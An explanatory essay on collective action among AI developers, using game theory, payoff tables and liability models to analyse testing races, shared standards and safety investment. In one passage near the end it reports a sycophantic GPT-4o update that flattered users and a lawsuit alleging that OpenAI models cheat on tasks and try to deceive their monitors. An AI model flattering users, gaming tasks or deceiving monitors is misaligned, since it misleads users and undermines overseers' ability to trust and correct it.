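# Convergent and divergent interests among AI developers and society

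## What it means for interests to converge or diverge

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build large AI models and sell access to them. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but the outcome for each of them, and for everyone else, depends on what they all do. Social scientists study such situations as collective action. For AI, the main question is when a developer acting in its own interest also does what is best for the group, and when it gains by making the group worse off. The answer can differ between two decisions the same company makes in the same year.

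The Model Context Protocol is a case where self-interest worked well. It is a published format that lets an AI application reach outside data and tools, such as a company's files. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Within about a year, rival products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Adoption was voluntary. A connector built in the common format works with every product that uses the format, so a developer that joins gets more tools for its own customers and makes the format more useful to the others. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

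OpenAI's GPT-4 was tested for six months before release, while the testers of its later model o3 got days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which retold an April 2025 Financial Times report. People involved said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers described having days where they used to have weeks. Both accounts rest on what insiders told reporters, and rivalry is probably not the only cause, since Axios also found that good tests were becoming too expensive as they used more computing power. But if each developer would like everyone to test for longer, and cuts its own tests only because the others might cut theirs, then each acts sensibly and together they release riskier products without any of them getting further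 ahead.

Interests are convergent when the action that is best for each actor is also best for the group, and divergent when each actor gains by an action that leaves the group worse off if everyone takes it. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made this the main distinction in their 2021 primer on collective action and AI. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's summary of the primer, gives a race between adversaries as an example of divergent interests and the establishment of common platforms by developers as an example of convergent ones. Interests don't always diverge in a race, which may bring useful AI sooner. De Neufville and Baum consider a race dangerous only where the wish to be fast conflicts with the common interest in safety.

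Collective action is easier when interests converge. According to De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, its difficulty also depends on what sort of good is at stake and whether one actor's effort is enough or many have to contribute.

### Equilibrium, externality and free riding

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Once every toolmaker writes for one protocol, a toolmaker that switches to another loses its users, so the common protocol is an equilibrium. Very short tests may also be an equilibrium. If every developer tests for three days, one that goes back to three weeks launches late while the others carry on as before. An equilibrium is stable, but every actor in it may prefer a different outcome.

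An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, illustrate it with cars in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, and a car that cannot stop in time endangers pedestrians who did not buy it. Their AI example is software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Bias in that software is more likely to hurt the defendant than the agency that bought it. A company loses revenue when its customers are unhappy, but people who are not customers cannot put that pressure on it, so the three authors expect companies to spend too little on protecting them.

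Goods differ in two ways that affect who will pay for them. A good is excludable if its provider can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. An hour on a computer chip is both. A set of safety tests that developers share for a membership fee is excludable but not rivalrous, since one more member can run the tests without using them up. A volunteer-run website that AI companies copy for training data is rivalrous but not excludable, since anyone can visit and each visit takes some of its capacity. A published method for making models safer is neither, which makes it what economists call a public good. De Neufville thinks interests are easiest to align for goods like the shared tests, because the provider can charge whoever benefits and the supply does not run out.

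Nobody can be charged for using a public good, and this encourages free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) built a general theory on this. He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it as a single person would, contrary to what many earlier social scientists had assumed. When a group reaches a common goal, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one member's help also makes no visible difference to the result. So if members think only of their own advantage, each leaves the work to the others, and the goal they all want goes unmet. Olson made exceptions for small groups, for coercion, and for groups that can offer contributors a separate reward.

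His model was a market with many small sellers. All of them want a high price, but while the price is above the cost of producing one more unit, each earns more by producing more. When they all do this, the price falls and so do their profits. A seller who expects this and cuts output alone does even worse, because the price falls anyway and there is less to sell. Lobbying works the same way, because a producer who gives nothing to the campaign for a tariff still gets the tariff.

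Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one member's departure, so nobody changes plans because of it. Members therefore have no reason to contribute for fear that others would follow them out. He used the example of the state to argue that loyalty isn't enough to make them contribute either. States can draw on patriotism and often a common culture, and they provide law and order that everybody needs, yet no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

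It is less clear how much of this applies to AI developers, because there are so few at the frontier. If two identical firms share an interest, each gets half the benefit of whatever it does for both. Among ten firms, each gets a tenth, and among a million people, each gets a millionth. Olson (2008) uses this reasoning in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, to explain why small groups do better. Firms in a small group also notice what the others are doing and can bargain with them. In his 1965 book, Olson still expected most small groups to make less effort than would be best for them jointly. He is more hopeful in the dictionary entry, provided that there is time to bargain, but AI developers may not have much time.

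### Five kinds of game

Game theorists sort situations by what each player would do, given what the others do. Free riding on a large group is only one possible pattern. Five simple games describe many of the situations AI developers face, and they differ in when it is in a developer's interest to do its part.

| Game | When a developer gains by doing its part | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Always, whatever the others do | Convergent |
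| Coordination | When its choice matches the others' choice | Convergent, except over whose choice wins |
| Assurance (stag hunt) | When it expects the others to do their part | Mixed |
| Volunteer (chicken) | When it expects nobody else to do the job | Mixed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never, though all prefer that all do their part | Divergent |

Interests converge when a developer protects the files of its best model from theft. The developer has reason to do this whatever its rivals do about their own security, because the model is its most valuable property. Its rivals are safer too, because a thief could use the stolen model against anyone. They can still disagree about how much the developer should spend. Part of the benefit goes to other people, so the developer may spend less than they would like.

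Players in a coordination game gain by making matching choices, as users of the Model Context Protocol do. They may still care which choice they all make. A company whose own format becomes the standard has less to rebuild, so every company has some reason to push for its own. Members of the protocol's foundation do seem to care, since eight of them each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", according to the technology news site The Stack. Even so, the gain from matching seems to outweigh the disagreement over which standard to use. Google adopted the protocol even though it did not write it. In the founding announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Richard Seroter, a Google Cloud manager, said that new technology needs shared standards to spread widely. Google's Gemini was already using the protocol by then, which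 is better evidence than a quotation in a press release. De Neufville writes that interests "mostly align" in problems like this one, which seems about right.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can bring down a stag only together. Each hunter will wait for the stag only if he trusts the others to do the same. Slowing down AI development could be a game of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not believe that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). (Scaling means building models with more and more computing power.) Suppose that every developer believes this and would slow down if it could count on its rivals to do so too. Then a general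 slowdown and a general rush are both equilibria, and which one comes about depends on what the developers expect of one another. OpenAI's statement alone does not show that it is such a developer, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would speed up as soon as its rivals slowed down, could have said the same thing.

In a volunteer game, trust has the opposite effect. Suppose every developer wants a reliable public test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The test is expensive to build, but one is enough for everybody. Each developer would build it if nobody else did, but would prefer that another developer did. (The game is also called Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.) A developer that is confident its rivals will build the test has less reason to build one itself, and Askell and colleagues note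 that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in games of this type. Olson suggests that the member that wants the good most will provide as much as suits it, and that the others, who get that amount for free, will have little or no reason to add to it. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group still gets the good, though perhaps less of it than it would have liked.

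Cutting tests to launch first is the standard AI example of a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. A developer that cuts its tests gets ahead if the others test thoroughly, and avoids falling behind if they cut theirs too. All the developers therefore cut their tests, and they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that Olson's argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players instead of two.

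The story holds only if being first is worth a good deal, an assumption that Askell and colleagues admit may be wrong. It also matters whether the players meet only once. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, which is easier to solve. According to Askell and colleagues, any change to the payoffs or to the players' trust that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but some changes that solve the stag hunt would not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

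### The industry interest and the social interest

So far, it has been unclear who belongs to "the group". De Neufville writes in some places of "the group as a whole" and in others of "society as a whole", and for AI these can be very different sets of people. The industry interest is what is best for AI developers as a whole. The social interest is what is best for everyone affected, including people who neither build nor buy AI.

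The term "collective interest" is meaningful only when the group is specified, and prices are the clearest example. When AI developers undercut one another to win customers, they all end up with lower profits. This is a prisoner's dilemma among the developers, but it gives their customers cheaper AI. A cartel, which is an agreement among sellers to keep prices up, would solve the developers' problem at the customers' expense, and Askell and colleagues note that antitrust law exists partly to prevent it. The same price war is therefore a case of divergent interests if the group is the industry, and close to a case of convergent interests if the group is society.

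Olson had already made the similar observation that a public good is always a good for some particular group. A street parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands to see it. A tariff is a public good for the industry that asked for it, and removing it would be a public good for that industry's customers.

The interests of developers and society can converge on safety. Askell and colleagues describe a race that pushes safety below both the level that is best for society and the level developers themselves would prefer, and they compare it to pollution. In such a race, an agreement among developers helps both groups, though perhaps not equally. Suppose competition has cut testing to three days, developers would jointly choose three weeks, and the public, which would bear most of the harm from a disaster,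 would choose three months. Agreeing on three weeks would end the developers' dilemma and make the public safer. But the public would still carry a risk it would not have accepted, because the harm to outsiders is an externality of the whole industry, and no deal among developers takes it into account.

This also makes agreements between developers hard for outsiders to judge. An agreement to delay model releases might end a race that compromises safety, keep prices high by holding back better products, or do both.

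The social interest is also hard to define because people's interests differ. Askell and colleagues note that the people who gain from automation may not be the people who lose their jobs to it. Future generations have no way to penalise a company that harms them. Anyone who appeals to the social interest has to decide how much weight to give each group, and none of the five games specifies those weights.

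Olson's theory suggests that a few large companies can organise fairly easily, while the many people affected by what they do cannot. Olson wrote that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers. He also quoted Adam Smith's complaint that when people of the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public". Smith was thinking of prices, but for AI safety the small number of developers is both a worry and a help, because the conditions that would let them fix prices would also let them agree to test for longer.

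## How to tell which situation you are in

Four numbers for each developer and two subtractions are enough to sort most decisions into the games described above. The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the actors, the group and the choice. "Take safety seriously" is too vague to have a payoff. "Test the next model for three weeks, or for three days" is something a company can actually do. The group may be the developers or everyone affected.
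2. Write down four payoffs for each actor: R if both take care, T if it skips care while the other takes it, S if it takes care alone, and P if neither does. (The letters are the usual ones in game theory, short for reward, temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment.)
3. Work out R−T and S−P. R−T is what an actor gains by taking care when the other does, and S−P is what it gains by taking care when the other doesn't.
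4. Add the effect on outsiders, which the four payoffs leave out.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong developers are each about to release a model, and each can test it thoroughly or rush it out. Each earns 10 if both test, but 4 if both rush, because buyers then trust neither product. The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be tens of millions of dollars.

Both developers prefer both testing to both rushing. Which situation they are in then depends on what happens when only one tests. A developer that rushes while its rival tests might win customers who never switch back, making T 12, or buyers might notice the difference and stay away, making T 8. The developer that tests alone might attract banks and hospitals that pay extra for a reliable model, making S 5, or it might lose most of the market by launching late, making S 2. These possibilities give four combinations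 of T and S.

| T | S | R−T | S−P | Game | Testing pays if the chance that the rival tests is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | +2 | +1 | No conflict | anything at all |
| 8 | 2 | +2 | −2 | Assurance | at least 1/2 |
| 12 | 5 | −2 | +1 | Volunteer | at most 1/3 |
| 12 | 2 | −2 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma | never high or low enough |

R and P are the same in every row, so an analyst can't tell the games apart just by knowing that everyone prefers a careful industry to a careless one. The analyst has to find out what happens to a company that is careful when the others are careless, or the reverse.

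It still helps to compare R with P first. If R were 3 instead of 10 in the last row, both developers would rush and be happy with the result, since each prefers 4 to 3. This game, called Deadlock, has the same two minus signs as the prisoner's dilemma, but the developers have nothing to gain from an agreement.

A coordination game has the same signs as an assurance game, a plus and then a minus. Its two choices are something like "use format A" and "use format B", and one has to check whether both players prefer the same matching outcome.

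The payoffs may also differ between the actors. Suppose the market leader faces the numbers in the first row and a smaller rival those in the last. The leader tests and the rival rushes, whatever the other does, and they end up with 5 and 12. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar outcome in a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Under some conditions the state in front pauses, since it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. You would miss this outcome if you assumed that everybody had the same payoffs.

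For the last step, suppose outsiders lose 5 from each rushed launch. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both developers rush instead of taking care, their combined payoff falls by 12, from 20 to 8, and society as a whole loses 22. The developers and the public both want this problem solved, though the public wants it more. In the Deadlock version, the developers together gain 2 by rushing while outsiders lose 10, so society needs a rule that no developer would ask for.

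### How much trust it takes

In an assurance game, a developer has to judge how likely its rival is to take care. Call that probability p (a small letter, to keep it apart from the payoff P). Testing then brings pR + (1−p)S on average, and rushing brings pT + (1−p)P. Testing is at least as good when

p(R−T) ≥ (1−p)(P−S).

The left side is the chance that the rival tests, multiplied by what a developer gains by testing in that case. The right side is the chance that the rival rushes, multiplied by what the developer loses by testing in that case.

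With T at 8 and S at 2, the condition is 2p ≥ 2(1−p), so testing is worthwhile once p reaches 0.5. With T at 12 and S at 2, it becomes −2p ≥ 2(1−p), which simplifies to 0 ≥ 2. No level of trust satisfies this, so appeals to trust cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the volunteer game the inequality reverses, and testing is worthwhile only if p is a third or less.

The signs of the payoff differences identify the game, but how hard it is to cooperate also depends on their sizes. If T in the assurance case rises from 8 to 9, the confidence each developer needs that the other will be careful rises from a half to two thirds. At 9.9 it is above 95%. This is still an assurance game, and two careful developers would still have no reason to change, but hardly any real company is that sure of a competitor.

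### Five factors that help

Askell and colleagues use the same inequality with different letters, and draw from it five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High Trust: p is high.
- Shared Upside: R is high, so all do well when all take care.
- Low Exposure: S is high, so a developer that takes care alone loses little by it.
- Low Advantage: T is low, so there is little to gain by exploiting a careful rival.
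- Shared Downside: P is low, so all do badly when nobody takes care.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had already listed the same five conditions for cooperation between states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

R and T determine whether developers will keep testing carefully once everyone does, while S and P determine whether anyone will start while the others are still rushing. Cutting T from 12 to 8 in the prisoner's dilemma above produces an assurance game, in which two developers who are both testing will continue, but two who are both rushing may also continue. Raising S from 2 to 5 instead produces a volunteer game, in which one developer tests and the other takes advantage of it. Only both changes together make testing the best choice whatever the rival does.

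Shared Downside is unusual because it helps by making failure worse. If P falls from 4 to 1 in the assurance case, testing alone (worth 2) beats joining the rush. Nobody should want accidents to be more harmful for that reason. But if developers have underestimated the damage, better information about it has the same effect, because they act on the payoffs they believe in.

One developer's mistaken beliefs can also do harm by changing how a rival acts. Askell and colleagues describe a developer that sees little danger in its own system and so sees little harm in rushing. A more cautious rival that knows this expects it to rush, and may then rush as well, even though the rival has judged the danger correctly. Askell and colleagues also expect developers to be more tempted to skip care in close races, where a small lead is easy to overturn.

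Customers can improve all four payoffs by paying more for safe products and less for unsafe ones, but only if they can tell which is which. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can. In the example, a buyer who can't tell three weeks of testing from three days will not pay extra for the longer testing, so S will be nearer 2 than 5.

### Whose effort counts

The payoffs are often hard to quantify, but looking at how separate efforts combine can give a good first guess. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that rule with two others. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least careful member provides. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its best member provides, and the other efforts add nothing.

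Suppose that contributing costs a developer 4. The payoffs then follow from the rule.

| Rule | AI example | What a contribution is worth to each developer | R, T, S, P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Reports to a shared list of model failures | 3 for every report | 2, 3, −1, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | Guarding a dangerous method that both know | 10, if both guard it | 6, 0, −4, 0 | Assurance |
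| Best shot | A test for help with biological weapons | 10, if anyone builds it | 6, 10, 6, 0 | Volunteer |

If a report were worth 5 to each developer instead of 3, each would report out of self-interest and there would be no conflict. In the best-shot row, the developers' combined payoff is highest when only one of them builds the test (16, against 12 if both do), so the group should not always aim for everyone to take care.

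Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the best amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum, and most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this prediction with experiments. Free riding is harder when one's own carelessness ruins the result than when somebody else's success is enough.

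Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes the three rules for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Under the weakest-link rule, the person who gains least from reliability, relative to the cost of effort, sets the level for everyone. When costs differ, adding people makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding people makes the system more reliable. So if several AI developers hold the same secret, a new developer that finds security expensive could leave it less protected, even if every other company is careful.

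Trust also gets harder as the group grows. If a developer has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all five are trustworthy is only 59%.

The outcome also depends on whether the developers choose at the same time or in turn. Varian found that under the weakest-link rule, if one player moves first and the other can see its choice, only the best of the possible equilibria remains, because the first mover knows that the second will match its effort up to the level the second wants. Under the other two rules, the result is the same as when both move at once, or worse, because the first mover can deliberately do nothing and leave the work to the other. A public commitment to go first is therefore useful for guarding a shared secret but may be a poor idea for funding a shared test.

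Varian's "social" optimum adds up only the payoffs of the people in the system. Applied to AI developers, it would measure only the industry's interest.

Sometimes a single member gains enough to act alone. Olson called such a group privileged. Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book, defines it as one in which a public good is worth more to members than the full cost of supplying it by themselves. In terms of the four payoffs, a group is privileged if S−P is positive for any member. Suppose the test for help with biological weapons costs 4 and is worth 10 to a large developer and 3 to a small one. The large developer would gain 6 by building it alone, while the small one would lose 1. The large developer knows it has nothing to gain by waiting, so it builds the test. The industry is then privileged for this test, though it may not be for anything more expensive.

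If no single developer gains enough to pay for the test alone, a few together still might. Two developers that each value the test at 3 could split its cost of 4 and both benefit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, since each developer would prefer that the other pay. They may also resent the companies that pay nothing, and they can't punish those companies by stopping work without harming themselves.

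### Common misreadings

A competition can be one of several games, though many people assume it is always a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, brinkmanship with chicken and standard-setting with coordination. These are reasonable first guesses, but the topic alone doesn't determine which game the parties are playing. In the benchmark's scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister faces a prisoner's dilemma because the minister's best outcome, as written, is to build up while the rival holds back. If a one-sided build-up were likely to start a war, the same negotiation could be an assurance game like the stag hunt.

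Researchers disagree in this way about a race to very advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states in a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They reason that if the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for, racing could also provoke a war or leave nobody in control of the technology, so a state would rather hold back if its rival did. In our terms, they think R is above T.

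*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but creates a danger that both share. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected gain from being first outweighs that danger. If the gain is smaller, holding back together is also an equilibrium. In either case, S (the payoff from holding back alone) is below P (the payoff when both accelerate), because a country that holds back alone still bears the shared danger and is less likely to win. The dispute is therefore about the size of T (the payoff from accelerating alone), and calling the situation a race does not settle it.

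Public statements are a poor source for that number. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible by the laboratory heads' own estimates. But in the post's model, the answer also depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make the race an assurance game. If the two are equally large, it takes a 50% chance. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 10% could therefore be playing either game. One reader of the post added that a person who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

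Roussel and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they treat open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They acknowledge that worry among researchers and the public need not change policy. The institutes are better evidence than the polls because governments have to pay for them, but a government can fund an institute and still race to develop AI. A developer's actions when caution puts it at a disadvantage are more informative than its statements. Even then, a company that delays a launch while its rival goes ahead may be doing so out of concern for safety or because its product doesn't work yet.

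Too short a time horizon can change which game is being played. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs over at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, and the player who got furthest won a bonus of 100. But a winner could lose everything, and that risk rose with the share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

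In a single round, R was 1, T was 2.4, S was 0.6 and P was 2. That is Deadlock, since both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Over a whole race, if players must choose once between always safe and always unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, R is 59, T about 49, S about 5 and P about 27. This is an assurance game, and the trust formula gives a threshold of about 0.68. At a maximum risk of 90%, the threshold is about 0.03.

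Real players could switch between rounds. Always playing safe is then no longer an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, take a half-step lead and then play safe to the end at almost no risk. Anyone who uses the four payoffs should therefore ask whether the choice is all or nothing, or whether a small breach would be enough to win.

The players also didn't behave as the payoffs would suggest. On average, they chose unsafe development 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. These were online volunteers playing for small sums, and companies have more time to calculate. Still, the test shows only what would be in an actor's interest, and predicting what the actor will do requires further evidence.

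The most serious mistake is probably to treat the industry's interests as society's. A price war can have the same four payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above, with high prices in place of thorough testing, so you can't tell a price agreement from an agreement to test by looking only at the developers' payoffs. But if high prices cost customers 20, society as a whole gets 0 with the price agreement (20 for the developers minus 20 for their customers) and 8 without it.

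## Safety work that pays the developer who does it

A developer that makes its model safer usually keeps part of the benefit. A bank may pay more for a model that rarely invents an account balance, and a company whose models cause fewer accidents faces fewer lawsuits. In the first row of the testing example above, returns like these made careful testing the best choice whatever the rival did. They can pay for a good deal of safety work without any agreement or regulation, but a developer guided by them will often stop earlier than the public would like.

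### Who rewards safety

Askell and colleagues draw on the economics of product safety. A careless seller loses buyers who can see that its product is unsafe, and it loses later sales as its reputation suffers. Injured customers can sue, and regulators can impose fines or new rules. These incentives are strongest for a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. If markets worked well and everyone knew the expected harm, companies would invest the amount in safety that is best for society.

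The threat of new rules is a weaker incentive for safety when the rules would also apply to a developer's rivals. If one of five similar developers has an accident that leads to stricter rules for all of them, it bears about a fifth of the cost and its rivals bear the rest. Reputational damage is also shared when the public blames "AI" rather than the company.

A reputation for safety can also help a developer hire skilled researchers when it is short of them. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run, fund and staff companies care about more than profit, and that staff at technology companies have already shown concern about what they build. They still analyse developers as if only profit counted, as a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them behave that way. The State of AI, a news site, describes an employee named Coxon who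 joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. Coxon later said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving forward.

Besides paying for testing and research, a developer may have to make a product less useful or give up a profitable one altogether for the sake of safety. Lowering a self-driving car's top speed, for example, makes it safer but less useful. The developer has to weigh these losses against whatever share of the benefit it receives.

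### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is the best-known case in which improving a model's behaviour also helped sell it. Early large language models continued whatever text a user typed, so they might respond to a question with more questions, or with abuse. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the first model to produce answers the second would score highly.

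The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The extra training for the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its paying customers in January 2022. It used a similar method for ChatGPT, which launched that November and gained a million users within five days.

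Nobody can say how much of that success came from the training, since ChatGPT was also free and easy to use. But this kind of safety work could pay because the person who chose the product saw the improvement in almost every answer, and the developer did not have to persuade anyone that a hidden danger had shrunk.

A model can also please users while being unsafe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, explaining that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to users. They contend that its chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. If they are right, some of the agreeableness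 that attracts customers is a hazard. California makes a different complaint, that OpenAI's newer models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. A customer who sees only the finished answer is unlikely to notice this.

### Where a developer stops

Suppose a developer bears a share s of the harm its model causes, through lost sales, damages and fines, and other people bear the rest. Another unit of safety work is worthwhile to the developer if s times the harm it averts exceeds its cost, so the developer stops when the two are equal. Society would like the work to continue until all the harm averted by another unit equals its cost.

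Let the expected harm be 100e^(−x) after x units of work, and let each unit cost 10, both in millions of dollars. Each full unit then removes about 63% of the harm that is left. With this formula, the rate at which further work averts harm is the same as the harm remaining, so society wants work to go on until

100e^(−x) = 10, which gives x = 2.30.

A developer that bears a quarter of the harm stops where

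25e^(−x) = 10, which gives x = 0.92.

It leaves expected harm of 40 instead of 10. Other shares give other stopping points.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Units of safety work | Expected harm left | Harm plus cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.30 | 10 | 33 |
| Half | 1.61 | 20 | 36 |
| A quarter | 0.92 | 40 | 49 |
| A tenth or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Even the developer that bears a quarter of the harm removes more than half of it out of self-interest. To do what society wants, it would have to spend another 13.9 on safety and would reduce the harm it bears by only 7.5, so it would lose 6.4 while everyone else gained 22.5.

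The table also shows that partial liability can be useful. Raising the developer's share of the harm from a quarter to a half saves society about 13, and raising it from a half to the whole saves only 3 more. A developer that bears a twentieth of the harm does no safety work, and it still does none at a tenth, because even the first bit of work then costs it as much as it returns. These figures depend on the formula, but the pattern will be similar wherever the first precautions do the most good.

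Extra sales can make up for a developer bearing only a small share of the harm. Suppose that each unit of safety work also wins customers worth 6 to the developer that bears a quarter of the harm. Its net cost is then 4 per unit, so it continues the work to x = 1.83, which leaves expected harm of 16. If the customers were worth 7.5 per unit, it would do exactly as much safety work as society wants. If they were worth more, it would do too much, because it counts customers won from rivals as a gain, while the industry as a whole gains none.

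### A model of the AI supply chain

Most people use AI models through products made by companies other than the model's developer. Those companies have their own reasons to care about safety, partly because they can have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website gave wrong advice about a refund.

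Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what happens when several competing firms buy access to a model from one upstream provider. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and each agency pays for its own accidents in lost reputation or fines. The provider pays for none of them. Everyone tries to maximise profit, and they make their decisions in this order:

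1. The provider chooses how many examples of safe behaviour, n, to train the model on.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how many examples of its own, k, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the part of the cost that training cannot remove, and b is the accident cost that it can reduce. N is the effective amount of safety training, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as N grows. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own examples do.

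Each player anticipates the later steps, so the solution starts from the last one. Let A be the profit that a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by 1. If an example costs λ, the firm adds examples until

βAb/N^(β+1) = λ.

This is the marginal test again, with the harm the firm itself avoids on the left and the cost on the right. It gives every firm a target for N. If the provider has already supplied part of that target, the firm adds only the rest.

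#### Why the firms do more than suits the industry

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from the other firms. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from those customers. To maximise the joint profit of the firms and the provider, the condition above would need a smaller number in place of A. With m firms whose products are similar to degree γ, on a scale from 0 to 1, A is larger than that number by a factor of

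(2 + γ(m−2))/(2−γ).

For five firms with γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, the target grows with the square root of A, so each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise industry profit. If the firms agreed to stop this "wasteful" spending, their profits would rise and customers would get less safety, much as price fixing would raise profits at customers' expense.

The firms can still do too little for their customers. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises combined profits and customer gains, leaving out direct harm from accidents. In the same example, the firms aim about 3% below that level, but about 9% above it if their products are closer substitutes (γ = 0.8).

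More competition does not always bring more safety. Adding firms lowers each firm's safety target, because each has fewer sales and lower profits to protect. Making the products more alike lowers the target at first and raises it only once they are close substitutes.

#### Why the provider may do less

An example that the provider adds helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider earns only what it can charge for access, which bargaining sets at a fraction of each firm's gain.

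Suppose there are ten firms, each with a target of 6, the provider gets half of the gain through a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5, and an example costs 1 for everybody. The industry would do best if the provider bought 25 examples, which would be worth 5 to each firm. The provider buys only 6.25, worth 2.5 to each firm, so each firm has to buy 2.5 more for itself than it would have if the provider had bought 25. The provider saves 18.75, and the firms together spend an extra 25.

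The model that customers use is just as safe whether the provider invests a little or a lot in safety, because the firms make up the difference. Low investment by the provider wastes money because ten firms must repeat work that the provider could have done once. It reduces safety only when the firms do no safety work of their own. As a group, the firms would pay for more upstream work, but they face a collective action problem because each bargains alone, after the provider has already chosen how much to invest.

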